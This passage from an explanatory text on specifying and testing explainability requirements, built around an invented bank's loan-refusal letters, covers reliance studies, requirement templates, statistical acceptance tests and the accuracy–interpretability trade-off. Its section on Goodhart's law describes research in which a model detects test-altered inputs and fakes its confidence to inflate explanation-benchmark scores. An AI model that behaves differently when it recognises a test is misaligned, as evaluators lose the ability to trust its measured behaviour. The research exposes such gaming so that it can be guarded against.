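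*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Participants received advice from an AI that drew on several kinds of input. Some saw only its overall advice, some also saw separate advice for each kind of input, some got an explanation in plain language, and some got everything. The advice was right in 75% of cases. The next table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what participants did per 100 cases, averaged over the whole experiment.

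| | Followed | Overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 54.2 | 20.8 | 75 |
| Advice wrong | 15.3 | 9.7 | 25 |
| Total | 69.5 | 30.5 | 100 |

People relied on the advice appropriately in 63.9% of cases, following right advice in 54.2% and overriding wrong advice in 9.7%. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they would have done better to follow the AI every time, which would have been appropriate in 75% of cases.

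Given the extra information, people followed the AI more often but got no better at distinguishing right from wrong advice. Since the AI was usually right, appropriate reliance still rose, from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 63.1% with separate advice, 63.9% with explanations and 66.9% with both.

If an explanation makes people follow all advice ten percentage points more often, and 75% of the advice is right, they gain 7.5 points on the right advice and lose 2.5 on the wrong advice. Their overall score rises by 5 points, almost exactly the improvement in the experiment. If only 40% of the advice were right, they would gain 4 points and lose 6. The bank should therefore report the results for right and wrong predictions separately. If it reports a single figure, it could think that its loan officers have become better at catching mistakes when they are only following the model's advice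 more often.

The form of an explanation may affect over-reliance, which *AI Knows Best?* (2025) measures as how often people were wrong when the AI was wrong. The study compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When they saw only the AI's suggested answer, over-reliance was 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for the online participants. People would have made some of these errors without the AI, but a control group that saw no suggestions did significantly better. Adding the AI's written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect.

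The tutors were less prone to over-reliance than the online participants in most conditions, but the difference was not significant when they were given only the written reasoning. A fluent argument may cancel some of the benefit of expertise, though the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for that. A bank that uses a language model should at least compare a paragraph of reasoning with a screen that marks the relevant figures in the applicant's documents.

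Explanations can improve decisions. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies of people who hunted for mushrooms with AI help, where a mistake could be dangerous. Visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and more correct decisions, perhaps because people could compare a picture with the mushroom itself. A loan officer can likewise check an income figure against a payslip, but she has no such way to check a default probability of 0.31.

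Some over-reliance has nothing to do with explanations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. Those with access to AI advice almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy was not rewarded, they answered more questions than people without AI, but they got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. Paying people for accuracy helped only partly.

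The bank therefore needs at least three groups of loan officers in a trial: one without the model, one with its predictions, and one with predictions and explanations. Otherwise it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

Testers also need to know which predictions are wrong, which is harder for loans than for mushrooms. If a borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.31 repays, that doesn't prove the model wrong, because 69% of such borrowers should repay. Testers can instead plant errors in old applications, for instance by recording a monthly income as a yearly one, and count how often loan officers notice that the prediction can't be trusted.

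### Three criteria for the information

Requirements researchers have tried to organize these measures. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, observe that nobody has established a gold standard for evaluation. In *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022), Speith had argued that researchers hadn't even agreed on which criteria to evaluate. He proposed three for the information a system provides: comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability.

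The first two are familiar. The audience has to understand the information, and the information has to match what the system did. A fidelity requirement still has to name its measure, because the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare can favour different explanations. Assessability most naturally means that the information lets people judge the system. A bank's refusal letter that gives "missed payments and debt ratio" as reasons could be clear and accurate, but the applicant can't judge whether the refusal was justified unless she also sees that the bank counted three missed payments. If she missed only one, she then knows to dispute the count.

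Speith's article is a vision paper, meant to start a discussion that leads others to develop suitable tests. The criteria make a useful checklist for the bank, but they don't cover outcomes, such as whether a loan officer makes better decisions.

### Judging explanations by their goal

*A Means to what End?* (Deters, Droste and Schneider, 2023) treats explainability as a means to goals such as transparency or user satisfaction. It groups its *heuristics*, rules of thumb that an expert uses to inspect a system, by goal. The bank's own list might look like this.

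| Goal | Heuristic for the expert |
|---|---|
| Applicants can dispute errors | The letter shows the figures the bank used and how to correct them |
| Applicants are satisfied | The letter is polite and no longer than a page |
| Loan officers catch bad predictions | The screen marks unusual or missing figures before the officer decides |

An expert can go through such a list in an afternoon, much less time than an experiment takes. Deters and colleagues tried theirs in a user study with a realistic prototype, and the results suggested that matching heuristics to goals can make the assessment effective. An expert who knows what a debt ratio is may still overlook that applicants don't, so the bank should use heuristics to improve a letter and then still test it on people.

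The same group later developed a quality model that breaks explainability down into aspects, criteria and metrics. *Literature references for the Explainability Quality Model* (2024) lists the papers each of these came from. Further work added questionnaires alongside the metrics and heuristics. Obaidi and colleagues conclude from this work that the right assessment depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A questionnaire suits a goal such as satisfaction, which people can report, but it works poorly for the third goal in the table, because a loan officer who misses a bad prediction doesn't know she missed it.

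One objection to this approach is that it makes explainability redundant as a requirement. If an explanation is good when it produces satisfaction, trust or better decisions, the bank could require those outcomes directly. It could then satisfy applicants by answering within an hour, or by approving more of them, without explaining anything.

The example also shows why the objection fails. Faster answers might satisfy applicants without telling them why the bank refused them, so a requirement for satisfaction can't replace a requirement for understanding. Understanding can be a means to an end and still have its own measure, just as brakes are a means to safety but engineers still test their stopping distance.

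Explainability can also harm the qualities it is supposed to serve, which would make little sense if it were only another name for them. Chazette and colleagues stress that its effects on other qualities can be negative as well as positive. The need for explanations recurs across very different products. Groen and colleagues class explainability among the general "stakeholder needs" that seem less tied to any single product than other qualities are.

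The objection is right that a score for explainability makes no sense without a purpose. No single scale can measure both a half-page letter and a technical report, and a bank's claim to be "80% explainable" is meaningless. But the bank can test separately whether applicants understand the letter and whether the letter achieves its goal. If complaints fall after the bank introduces the letters but applicants still can't name the figures that counted against them, something other than understanding must have reduced the complaints, perhaps the politer wording.

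## Writing a requirement that can be tested

No test result could show that a bank had failed the requirement "The system shall be explainable". *Position* includes a checklist for research papers, and one item is whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim about explainability. The same check is useful for requirements. A requirement isn't finished until someone can describe a result that would show the bank had failed it.

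### Repairing a vague requirement

Each draft in the table repairs a problem in the draft above it.

| Draft | What a tester still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| The system shall be explainable. | Who has to understand it |
| The system shall be explainable to refused applicants. | Which part of it they have to understand |
| Refused applicants shall understand why the bank refused them. | What an applicant who understands can do |
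| Refused applicants can name a change that would have led to approval. | How many of them have to manage it |
| At least 80% of refused applicants can name a change that would have led to approval. | Which refusals count, and what help people get |

The last two gaps are easy to close. The finished requirement might read: "After reading the refusal letter alone at home, at least 80% of applicants whom the bank refused because of the 0.25 cut-off can name a change in their figures that would have led to approval."

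The most important fix is to replace "understand" with an ability a tester can observe. Being able to name a change helps people decide whether to reapply, but it is only part of understanding, since they may still not know all the reasons for the refusal.

The finished requirement leaves out refusals caused by a lending rule, a doubtful payslip or a failed identity check. Those applicants need different information, so the bank should write separate requirements for them.

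### Choosing the measure and the threshold

Bersani and colleagues put the general form of such a requirement into a formula:

Q_E(M) ≥ ε

E is an explanation, M is the means that produces it, Q_E(M) is the measured quality of the explanation, and ε (epsilon) is the lowest acceptable quality. At the bank, M is the letter-writing software, Q_E(M) is the share of applicants who can name a change, and ε is 0.80. The score applies only to applicants, so the bank can't reuse it to show that auditors understand the model.

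A quality equal to the threshold is enough under the paper's formula, but in the sentence that introduces the formula, the requirement is a quality "greater than" the threshold. A letter that scores exactly 80% would pass under the formula but fail under the sentence. The difference hardly matters in a paper, but it could matter a lot in a contract with a software supplier.

The formula also leaves the choice of measure open, and both of the paper's examples have weaknesses. In one, a nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the requirement might be an average of at least 4. If a bank asked its applicants for such ratings, its letter would pass even if a quarter of them gave it a 1, as long as the rest gave it a 5. A requirement on the share of people who succeed avoids this problem.

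The other example runs several explainers on the same case and measures how much their explanations vary. The requirement is that 1 − σ exceeds 0.9, where σ is the amount of variation. Explainers that all make the same mistake would get a perfect score of 1.

Bersani and colleagues let the audience choose the threshold. This makes sense for a nurse who works with a robot every day, but future loan applicants aren't there when the bank writes its specification. If asked, most would presumably want everyone to understand the letter. The bank has the opposite incentive, since a low threshold is cheaper to meet. A reasonable compromise is for a consumer organisation to propose the threshold and someone who isn't responsible for the letters to approve it, before anybody sees a test result.

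Medicine leaflets offer a precedent for the pass mark. HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, requires in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* that 90% of literate adults can find the information a tester asks for, and that 90% of those can show they understand it. This means 81% must do both, which the agency translates into at least 16 of 20 participants. In the US, the FDA sometimes requires companies to study whether consumers understand the label of a nonprescription drug (*Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, 2010).

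The bank's 80% is therefore not unusually low, but it still allows many failures. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a year because of the cut-off (an invented figure), it would still meet the requirement if 2,000 of them could not name a useful change.

### Ten properties of a well-written requirement

*From Quality Properties to Practice* offers a guideline with ten properties that an explainability requirement should have. The researchers collected candidates from eight sources and interviews with three developers, then asked 20 practitioners which they found most useful. The faulty wordings in the table are invented.

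| Property | What the writer should do | Faulty wording at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Allow only one interpretation | "Explain refusals promptly" |
| Clarity | Make the intention obvious, in short active sentences | "Explanations, where refusals occur, shall be provided" |
| Understandability | Use language that everyone involved can follow | "Ensure counterfactual validity" |
| Verifiability | Name a measurable criterion | "The letter is user-friendly" |
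| Readability | Keep sentences short and words simple | A single sentence of 90 words |
| Structuredness | Follow a template | Three paragraphs of loose notes |
| Singularity | Cover one thing only | "Applicants understand the letter and auditors understand the model" |
| Objectivity | Rely on facts that someone can check | "The letter gives a good explanation" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and abbreviations | "State the DTI" |
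| Completeness | Name the actor, the trigger, the behaviour and the expected outcome | "Send an explanation" |

Some of these qualities overlap. Making a sentence clearer usually makes it more readable too, and a verifiable requirement is unlikely to be badly ambiguous. The list is more useful for finding faults in a draft than for scoring it.

The practitioners often put correctness among their top five properties, but the researchers left it out because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need. They left out suitability for the audience for the same reason. This is sensible for a writing guideline, but a requirement can then have all ten properties and still be the wrong one. For example, "Within 24 hours of a refusal, the software sends the applicant a letter that names two inputs" is clear, complete and easy to verify, but the letter could still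 confuse the applicant.

### A complete requirement sheet

It is hard to make a requirement both singular and complete, because a sentence that covers only one thing rarely has room for everything a tester needs. A template helps by keeping the requirement short and putting the details in separate fields. The 2024 framework by Habibullah and colleagues has a twelve-field template, which is filled in below for the loan refusal, with two extra fields at the end.

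| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Requirement ID | EX-01 |
| Requirement type | Explainability |
| Definition | An applicant can learn from the letter what would have changed the decision |
| Description | After reading the refusal letter, applicants can name a change in their figures that would have led to approval |
| Rationale | Applicants can dispute wrong figures and decide whether to reapply |
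| Importance level | Very important |
| System scope | Results: refusals caused by the 0.25 cut-off |
| Measurement | Share of test readers who name a change that leads to approval when a tester reruns the application |
| Measurement target | At least 80% of all such applicants, shown by a 95% Wilson interval that starts at 80% or higher |
| Trade-offs | SE-07, "Outsiders cannot copy the model": every letter reveals a little about how the model works |
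| Source | Interviews with refused applicants; EU Court of Justice, case C-203/22 |
| Responsible | Head of consumer lending |
| Audience (added) | Adults with no training in statistics |
| Context (added) | At home, with a few minutes and nobody to ask |

The original template has no field for the audience. That is a minor omission for a requirement on response time, but a serious one for explainability, which depends on who needs to understand the explanation. Three of the five practitioners who commented on the framework wanted it to take more account of stakeholders' roles.

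In *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer (2024) present a template whose early version had a place for a role. They removed the role after two of five experts at the German IT company adesso objected that it added nothing. A bank that uses the template for explainability should put the role back.

Their template includes a list of acceptance criteria, which lets a writer turn a vague goal into several tests. In their example, the goal is that the training data "must consist of high-quality data". The criteria are that the data contains no duplicates, that the two classes differ in size by at most 15%, and that a manual check of at least 10% of the labels found 95% of those correct.

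Even these numbers can be read in two ways. If one class has 540 records and the other has 460, the smaller class is 14.8% smaller than the larger one, which passes, but the larger class is 17.4% larger than the smaller one, which fails. The writer needs to state which class is the base for the percentage.

A numerical target can also be too strict to test. Habibullah and colleagues illustrate their template with a model that detects lane divisions on roads and must reach 99.99999% on the F-score, a common measure of accuracy. If that means about one error in ten million cases, a tester would need roughly 30 million cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the model meets the target. The bank should work out how large a test its target requires before anyone signs the sheet.

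Filling in a sheet takes time. Three of the five practitioners found it difficult and time-consuming to do so for every requirement, and suggestions for making it easier included optional fields and default values. Bajraktari and colleagues tried their template on three projects at a second company, Serapion, and heard that it wasn't needed while a team was still testing whether an idea worked, but was highly valuable later. The bank could keep full sheets for requirements that protect people outside the bank, and begin with one line for the others:

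- **Pipeline:** Using only the pipeline record, an outside auditor can find which step removed a loan record, and why, for at least 95 of 100 removed records that she picks at random.
- **Model:** After two hours with the model's description, a credit auditor correctly predicts at least 90 of 100 new decisions, half of them refusals.

Both requirements specify an audience, a task and a pass mark. The pipeline requirement tests whether the auditor can find a reason but not whether the reason is good, so somebody still has to read a sample of them. If the model's description is a surrogate, the bank also needs a requirement for the surrogate's fidelity to the model, measured separately for approvals and refusals.

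### Running the acceptance test

To test EX-01, the bank recruits people who match the audience. Each reads a letter about a different real refusal, with names removed, and imagines being the applicant. If everyone read the same letter, the test would cover only that letter, which might be easier than most.

The tester then asks an open question, such as "What could have been different so that the bank would have approved this loan?" With a multiple-choice question, some readers could succeed by guessing. The British rules in *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* require open questions that don't lead participants to the answer, and that check whether people know where to find the information and what to do with it.

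The tester needs rules for marking the answers. For the applicant with a predicted risk of 0.31, "two missed payments instead of three" is correct. "An income of 40,000" is also correct, as long as the tester lowers the applicant's debt ratio to match. "Earn more" is too vague to rerun, so the bank has to decide beforehand whether to count it as wrong or ask for an amount. Two people should mark the answers independently, because a generous marker could easily add a few percentage points to the share marked correct.

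Suppose 86 of 100 readers give a correct answer. That looks like a pass, but the requirement concerns all such applicants, and another 100 readers might have done worse. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share. Its lower end is:

lower end = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of readers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.86 and n = 100:

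lower end = [0.86 + 0.019 − 0.071] / 1.038 = 0.78

The interval runs from about 78% to 91%. The true share could be below 80%, so the bank hasn't shown that the letter meets the requirement. It hasn't shown that the letter fails either, because that would take an interval entirely below 80%. If 172 of 200 readers answer correctly, the share is still 86%, but the interval starts at about 80.5% and the letter passes.

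The number of readers therefore strongly affects the result. The next table shows how many correct answers a letter needs to pass, and how likely it is to pass if 86% of all applicants would answer correctly.

| Readers | Correct answers needed | Chance that this letter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (100%) | 5% |
| 50 | 46 (92%) | 15% |
| 100 | 88 (88%) | 34% |
| 200 | 172 (86%) | 55% |
| 400 | 336 (84%) | 89% |

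Even with 200 readers, a letter that is good enough will fail nearly half the time. The bank should either pay for about 400 readers or improve the letter until it is comfortably above the threshold.

The bank also has to fix the number of readers in advance. If it tests 100 people, dislikes the result and adds another 100, a bad letter gets a second chance to pass by luck. Rerunning the whole test has the same effect. A letter that works for exactly 80% of people has about a 2% chance of passing a test with 200 readers, but if the bank runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is roughly one in six. The bank should therefore report every test it runs.

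By this standard, the Croatian rule for medicine leaflets is lenient. If exactly 16 of 20 people succeed, the true share could plausibly be as low as 58%. A test of that size is a good way to find confusing passages in early drafts of the bank's letter, but it is weak evidence that four in five readers understand the final version.

If the bank asks several questions, each needs its own pass mark. Scores of 95%, 95% and 50% average 80%, even though half the readers got the third question wrong. The British leaflet rules forbid pooling results in this way and require companies to set the success criteria before testing.

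### Why practitioners struggle to measure explainability

Few teams seem to write requirements this precisely. For a 2023 study of practitioners, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning and analysed up to 30 survey responses. They concluded that explainability is among the qualities that are hard to measure because they are hard to quantify. Of the 25 people who answered a question about measurement baselines, 19 agreed that the lack of them was a challenge. It is an obstacle for the bank because nobody publishes the share of applicants who understand other banks' refusal letters. An engineer who measures a response time of two seconds, by contrast, knows roughly what other systems achieve.

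The researchers collected these answers between late 2020 and April 2022, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond. But more recent evidence supports their answers. Bajraktari and colleagues found that projects at adesso had no consistent format for non-functional requirements, and that missing details caused problems during implementation.

The eight Daimler Truck practitioners whom Habiba and colleagues studied tried three ways of writing explainability requirements down:

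- **Structured sentences** encouraged detail, but people were unsure how to make the requirements measurable, and mixed them up with requirements on transparency, fairness and accountability.
- **Use case diagrams**, which show who does what with a system, left out acceptance criteria and had no good place for a quality that affects many functions at once.
- **Graphs of goals and their conflicts** helped people to discuss trade-offs but were hard to manage.

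The vagueness also caused trouble later, when participants checked the requirements. They often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanations would help anyone understand the system, because the requirements contained nothing they could measure.

These results are preliminary, and only two or three people used each way of writing. Only one of the eight participants had at least seven years of experience in requirements engineering, so specialists might have done better.

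Software can help with the writing, but so far it mainly saves time. *From Quality Properties to Practice* builds its ten properties into a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, checks it against each property and suggests corrections. Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and three with the tool, which cut the average time by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen software developers then rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference in how well written the requirements were or how easy they would be to implement.

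Everyone wrote by hand first, so some of the saving probably came from practice. The saving could also plausibly be anywhere from none to more than half the time. Both sets of requirements followed the guideline, so the study can't show whether the ten properties make requirements better.

One of the tool's lowest-rated requirements was that explanations should make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, for example through tooltips and clear error messages. It didn't specify which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear or how to check that they worked. A newer language model might detect these gaps, but it couldn't fill them without information from the users. The saving of 26 seconds is also small compared with the work of finding out what applicants need and recruiting 400 readers.

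### Designing to the measure

When people aim for a precise threshold, they may meet it without achieving what it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after monetary measures became unreliable once central banks had adopted them as targets.

The bank's requirement is easy to exploit. Every letter could say, "We would have approved your loan if your income had been 200,000." If that is true, nearly all readers could repeat it, and the tester would rerun the application and get an approval. The letter would pass with a score close to 100% but be useless to almost everyone. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team that tries many versions of a letter and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to favour whatever is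 easiest to repeat.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how automatic measures of explanations can be gamed. The researchers studied explanations that highlight the most important words in a text. One measure of these explanations, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the model's confidence when a tester deletes the highlighted words. To raise this score, the researchers trained a detector to recognise texts with words missing. Their system returned the original model's answer for complete texts, but for incomplete ones it ignored that model and reported whatever confidence would earn the best score.

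On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness score of one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the trick, while the best score without it was 0.38. A supplier could similarly build a credit model that recognises the odd combinations of figures that testers create by deleting inputs.

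A score can lose its meaning even when nobody is cheating. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that researchers validate a score by studying the systems that exist at the time. That evidence may not apply to later systems that developers build to get a high score.

None of this is a good reason to go back to "The system shall be explainable", which is even easier to exploit because any letter satisfies it. A better response is to pair measures, so that a letter which exploits one of them fails another. Leue and colleagues take a step in this direction by calling an explanation good only if it is both correct and measurably helpful. The bank could add two requirements to EX-01:

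- **EX-02, correctness:** In at least 99% of letters, the stated change leads to approval when software reruns the application with all linked figures updated.
- **EX-03, feasibility:** No letter suggests an income more than 10% above the applicant's own.

The letter about an income of 200,000 would pass EX-01 and EX-02 but fail EX-03 for nearly everyone. Testers could also keep a few questions, such as which figures counted against the applicant, secret from the people who write the letters. If the score on the known question rises between versions while the scores on the secret ones stay flat, the letters are probably getting better only at passing the test.

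Pairing measures works only if they have different weaknesses. Hsia and colleagues also looked at sufficiency, which tests the model on the highlighted words alone. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both test the model on incomplete texts, so the same detector fooled both, even though the two measures seem complementary. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the detector raised one method's combined score from 0.16 to 1.00, the maximum. The bank's requirements are a safer combination, because one depends on what readers can do, one on the lending system's output and one on a simple limit.

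The bank also needs to test again when the model changes, because an update can give applicants different reasons for refusal, some of which may be harder to explain. The bank can rerun applications for EX-02 and check the limit in EX-03 after every update, but testing hundreds of readers each time would be too much work. It could repeat the reader test once a year, and sooner if an update changes the wording of the letters or noticeably changes which reasons they give.

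Retesting makes the size of each test even more important. A letter that works for 86% of applicants has about a 9% chance of passing four tests in a row with 200 readers each, and about a 63% chance with 400 readers each. The specification should therefore state what happens after an inconclusive result. For example, the bank could keep using the letter for three months while it runs a larger test, but withdraw it immediately if the whole interval is below 80%.

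## The trade-off with accuracy and other qualities

Even if a bank writes its requirements well, there may be no model that meets all of them. If its auditors can follow only a short decision tree, and the tree misjudges more applicants than a complicated model does, the bank has to give up some accuracy or some explainability. Many people expect this conflict, and Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes it as common in machine learning, particularly with neural networks. Others think it is rare in practice, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of the trade-off contentious.

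### Which requirements can cost accuracy

If people must be able to read the model, developers have fewer models to choose from, and this can make the predictions worse.

Developers can meet a requirement that people understand individual results without changing the model. If they add feature attributions to a finished model, it still gives the refused applicant 0.31. *Improving Explanations* makes this point about post-hoc methods, but adds that some may be less faithful because they work through a stand-in model. The bank keeps the model's accuracy but risks giving people wrong reasons. Habibullah and colleagues likewise expect the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to carry different weight for models and for results.

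Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in a law review, call explainable machine learning "fool's gold." Instead of relying on post-hoc explanations, they would rather people face the trade-off openly and accept that an interpretable model may sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere.

Explainability requirements on the pipeline mostly add work. Writing down why the developers dropped 1,000 loan records doesn't affect any prediction, but replacing a merged component with features that applicants recognise might change some predictions.

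### A limit that permits a tie

Some simple mathematics seems to prove that interpretable models must be worse. Let F be all the models that the developers could train, S the interpretable ones among them, and L(f) the error rate of model f on all future applicants. Then:

lowest L(f) in S ≥ lowest L(f) in F

The best interpretable model can match the best model overall but can't beat it, because it is also one of the candidates in F. The inequality also concerns the best model in each group, which developers can't identify with certainty from a limited number of past loans. A very flexible model can fit chance patterns in those loans and then do worse on new applicants than a simpler one. The dispute is therefore about how often the gap is large enough to matter, which mathematics alone can't settle.

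### Many good models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a prominent critic of the supposed trade-off. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is compatible with a large accuracy gap on one dataset, and finding no gap on another wouldn't show that gaps never occur.

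Rudin's current argument, set out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), starts from two claims that the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001. He observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He also held that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin replies that the first claim undermines the second, because if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

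Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂(f) is the share of the training cases that model f gets wrong, f̂ is the model with the lowest share, and θ is the margin. The *Rashomon ratio* is the number of models in this set divided by the number in F. Suppose the bank considers 1,000 trees, the best of them gets 13% of old loans wrong, and the bank accepts a margin of one percentage point. If 150 trees get at most 14% wrong, the ratio is 15%, and the bank needs only one of those 150 to be short enough to read.

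Noise makes this more likely. Noise here means that the outcome is partly random given the inputs: two applicants with identical figures may turn out differently because one of them loses her job. If chance flips each outcome with probability ρ, a model that would otherwise be wrong in a share e of cases has the following error rate:

noisy error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

Suppose that without noise a complicated model is wrong in 2% of cases and a simple one in 6%. If the Rashomon set includes only models within three percentage points of the lowest error rate, the simple model is outside it. If chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, the error rates become 21.2% and 23.6%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, which puts the simple model inside the set. The complicated model still captures more of the real pattern, but chance now causes most of both models' errors.

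Semenova and colleagues add an argument about how developers behave:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors.
2. With more variance, models that did well on the training data do worse on new data.
3. Developers notice this when they validate their models, and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is close to the best one, because bad models multiply faster than good ones as a class grows.

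They prove the first step for several kinds of noise. They prove the last step for decision trees under certain assumptions, and observe it on 19 datasets. The second step is weaker because it relies on an upper limit for the drop in performance that nobody can calculate in practice. The argument suggests that a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist, but someone still has to find it.

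Rudin thinks that accurate, sparse trees have become much easier to find. Breiman judged trees by CART, his own method from 1984, which builds a tree by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best one overall. Software can now find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes. Recent evidence supports Rudin's view only in part. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 79 of them with two classes. Optimised trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but, if anything, slightly less accurate. Better search seems to produce a smaller tree with about the same accuracy, which is still useful.

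Interpretable models can also lead to better data. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The power company's engineers could follow the logistic regression models, which allowed them to point out problems in the data. Correcting these problems improved the predictions.

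A large Rashomon set can also contain equally accurate models that disagree about a loan applicant. The bank's choice between them then decides whether she gets the loan, and an explanation of the chosen model won't show her that. But having a choice of models can also be useful. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different-looking curves, and asks which version best serves a particular user.

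### Images and language

The argument from noise doesn't apply where there is little noise. Rudin's example is a photograph of a chair, which shows a chair no matter how many times people label it. Noise also doesn't hide the difference between a model that has learned a rule and one that only approximates it when a complicated rule determines the right answer. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions a case of this kind. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language.

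Simple models can also be hard to interpret when their inputs are raw data. An auditor can understand a short decision tree that uses income and debt ratio, but she would learn almost nothing from one that uses the brightness of individual pixels, even if it were accurate. For images, sound and free text, the most accurate models are large neural networks, and restricting their form would usually make them much less accurate.

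This supports the division of labour suggested earlier for a bank that wants to use applicants' documents. A large network has a real advantage in reading an income from a payslip, because that task has a right answer. Repayment depends heavily on chance, so a scoring system that auditors can read may lose very little accuracy in predicting it.

### Students and houses

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and explainability on two public policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors knew which to visit. In both cases there were resources for only a quarter of the students or houses.

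They therefore used two measures. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Precision in the top quarter is the share of true positives among the quarter of cases the model ranks highest, which would get tutoring or an inspection.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
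| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and both kinds of model are too large for a person to read.

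Logistic regression loses almost no accuracy, and for the students it loses almost no precision either. For the houses, however, XGBoost's precision is seven percentage points higher than that of the best interpretable model. If assessors inspected a quarter of the houses, about 5,400, they would make about 380 more correct visits with XGBoost. A bank that can lend to only a limited number of people should likewise compare models on the applicants it would accept.

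Bell and colleagues then tested how well people understood the models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person worked with one interpretable model and one black box, and had to predict an output and name the most important input. On average, people did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree named the input at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

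As in the experiments on apartment prices, people did not always understand a readable model. But the study is only weak evidence that black boxes are as explainable as readable models. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove there is none, and some participants misunderstood the question about the most important input. People could also do well by combining common sense with the list of important inputs that everyone received. That works for typical students, but an auditor is looking for cases where a model behaves strangely. The user study also used the random forest as its black box, not the more accurate XGBoost, so it doesn't show that people understood the best model.

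### Newer results on tables of data

How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends heavily on whether its inputs matter in combination. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared several kinds of model on six datasets. The results for two of those datasets follow.

| Model | Bike rentals: typical error (lower is better) | Diabetes: AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.825 |
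| Additive model, one curve per input | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| Koike's model, 15 simple shapes | 66.0 | 0.824 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who has the condition than to a random person who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For diabetes, the simplest model is almost as good as the most complicated one. For bike rentals, letting the additive model include pairs of inputs halves its error, probably because the effect of the hour depends on the day. Commuters ride early on working days, and other people ride later at weekends. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly concludes that additive models perform worse when combinations of many inputs matter most, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

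Pairs also give an auditor more to read, up to 78 surfaces for the 13 inputs in the bike data. Koike argues that the curves and surfaces of standard additive models are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. His model uses only smooth hills and valleys, and on the bike data it keeps much of the benefit of pairs. The trade-off therefore exists even among models that people call interpretable.

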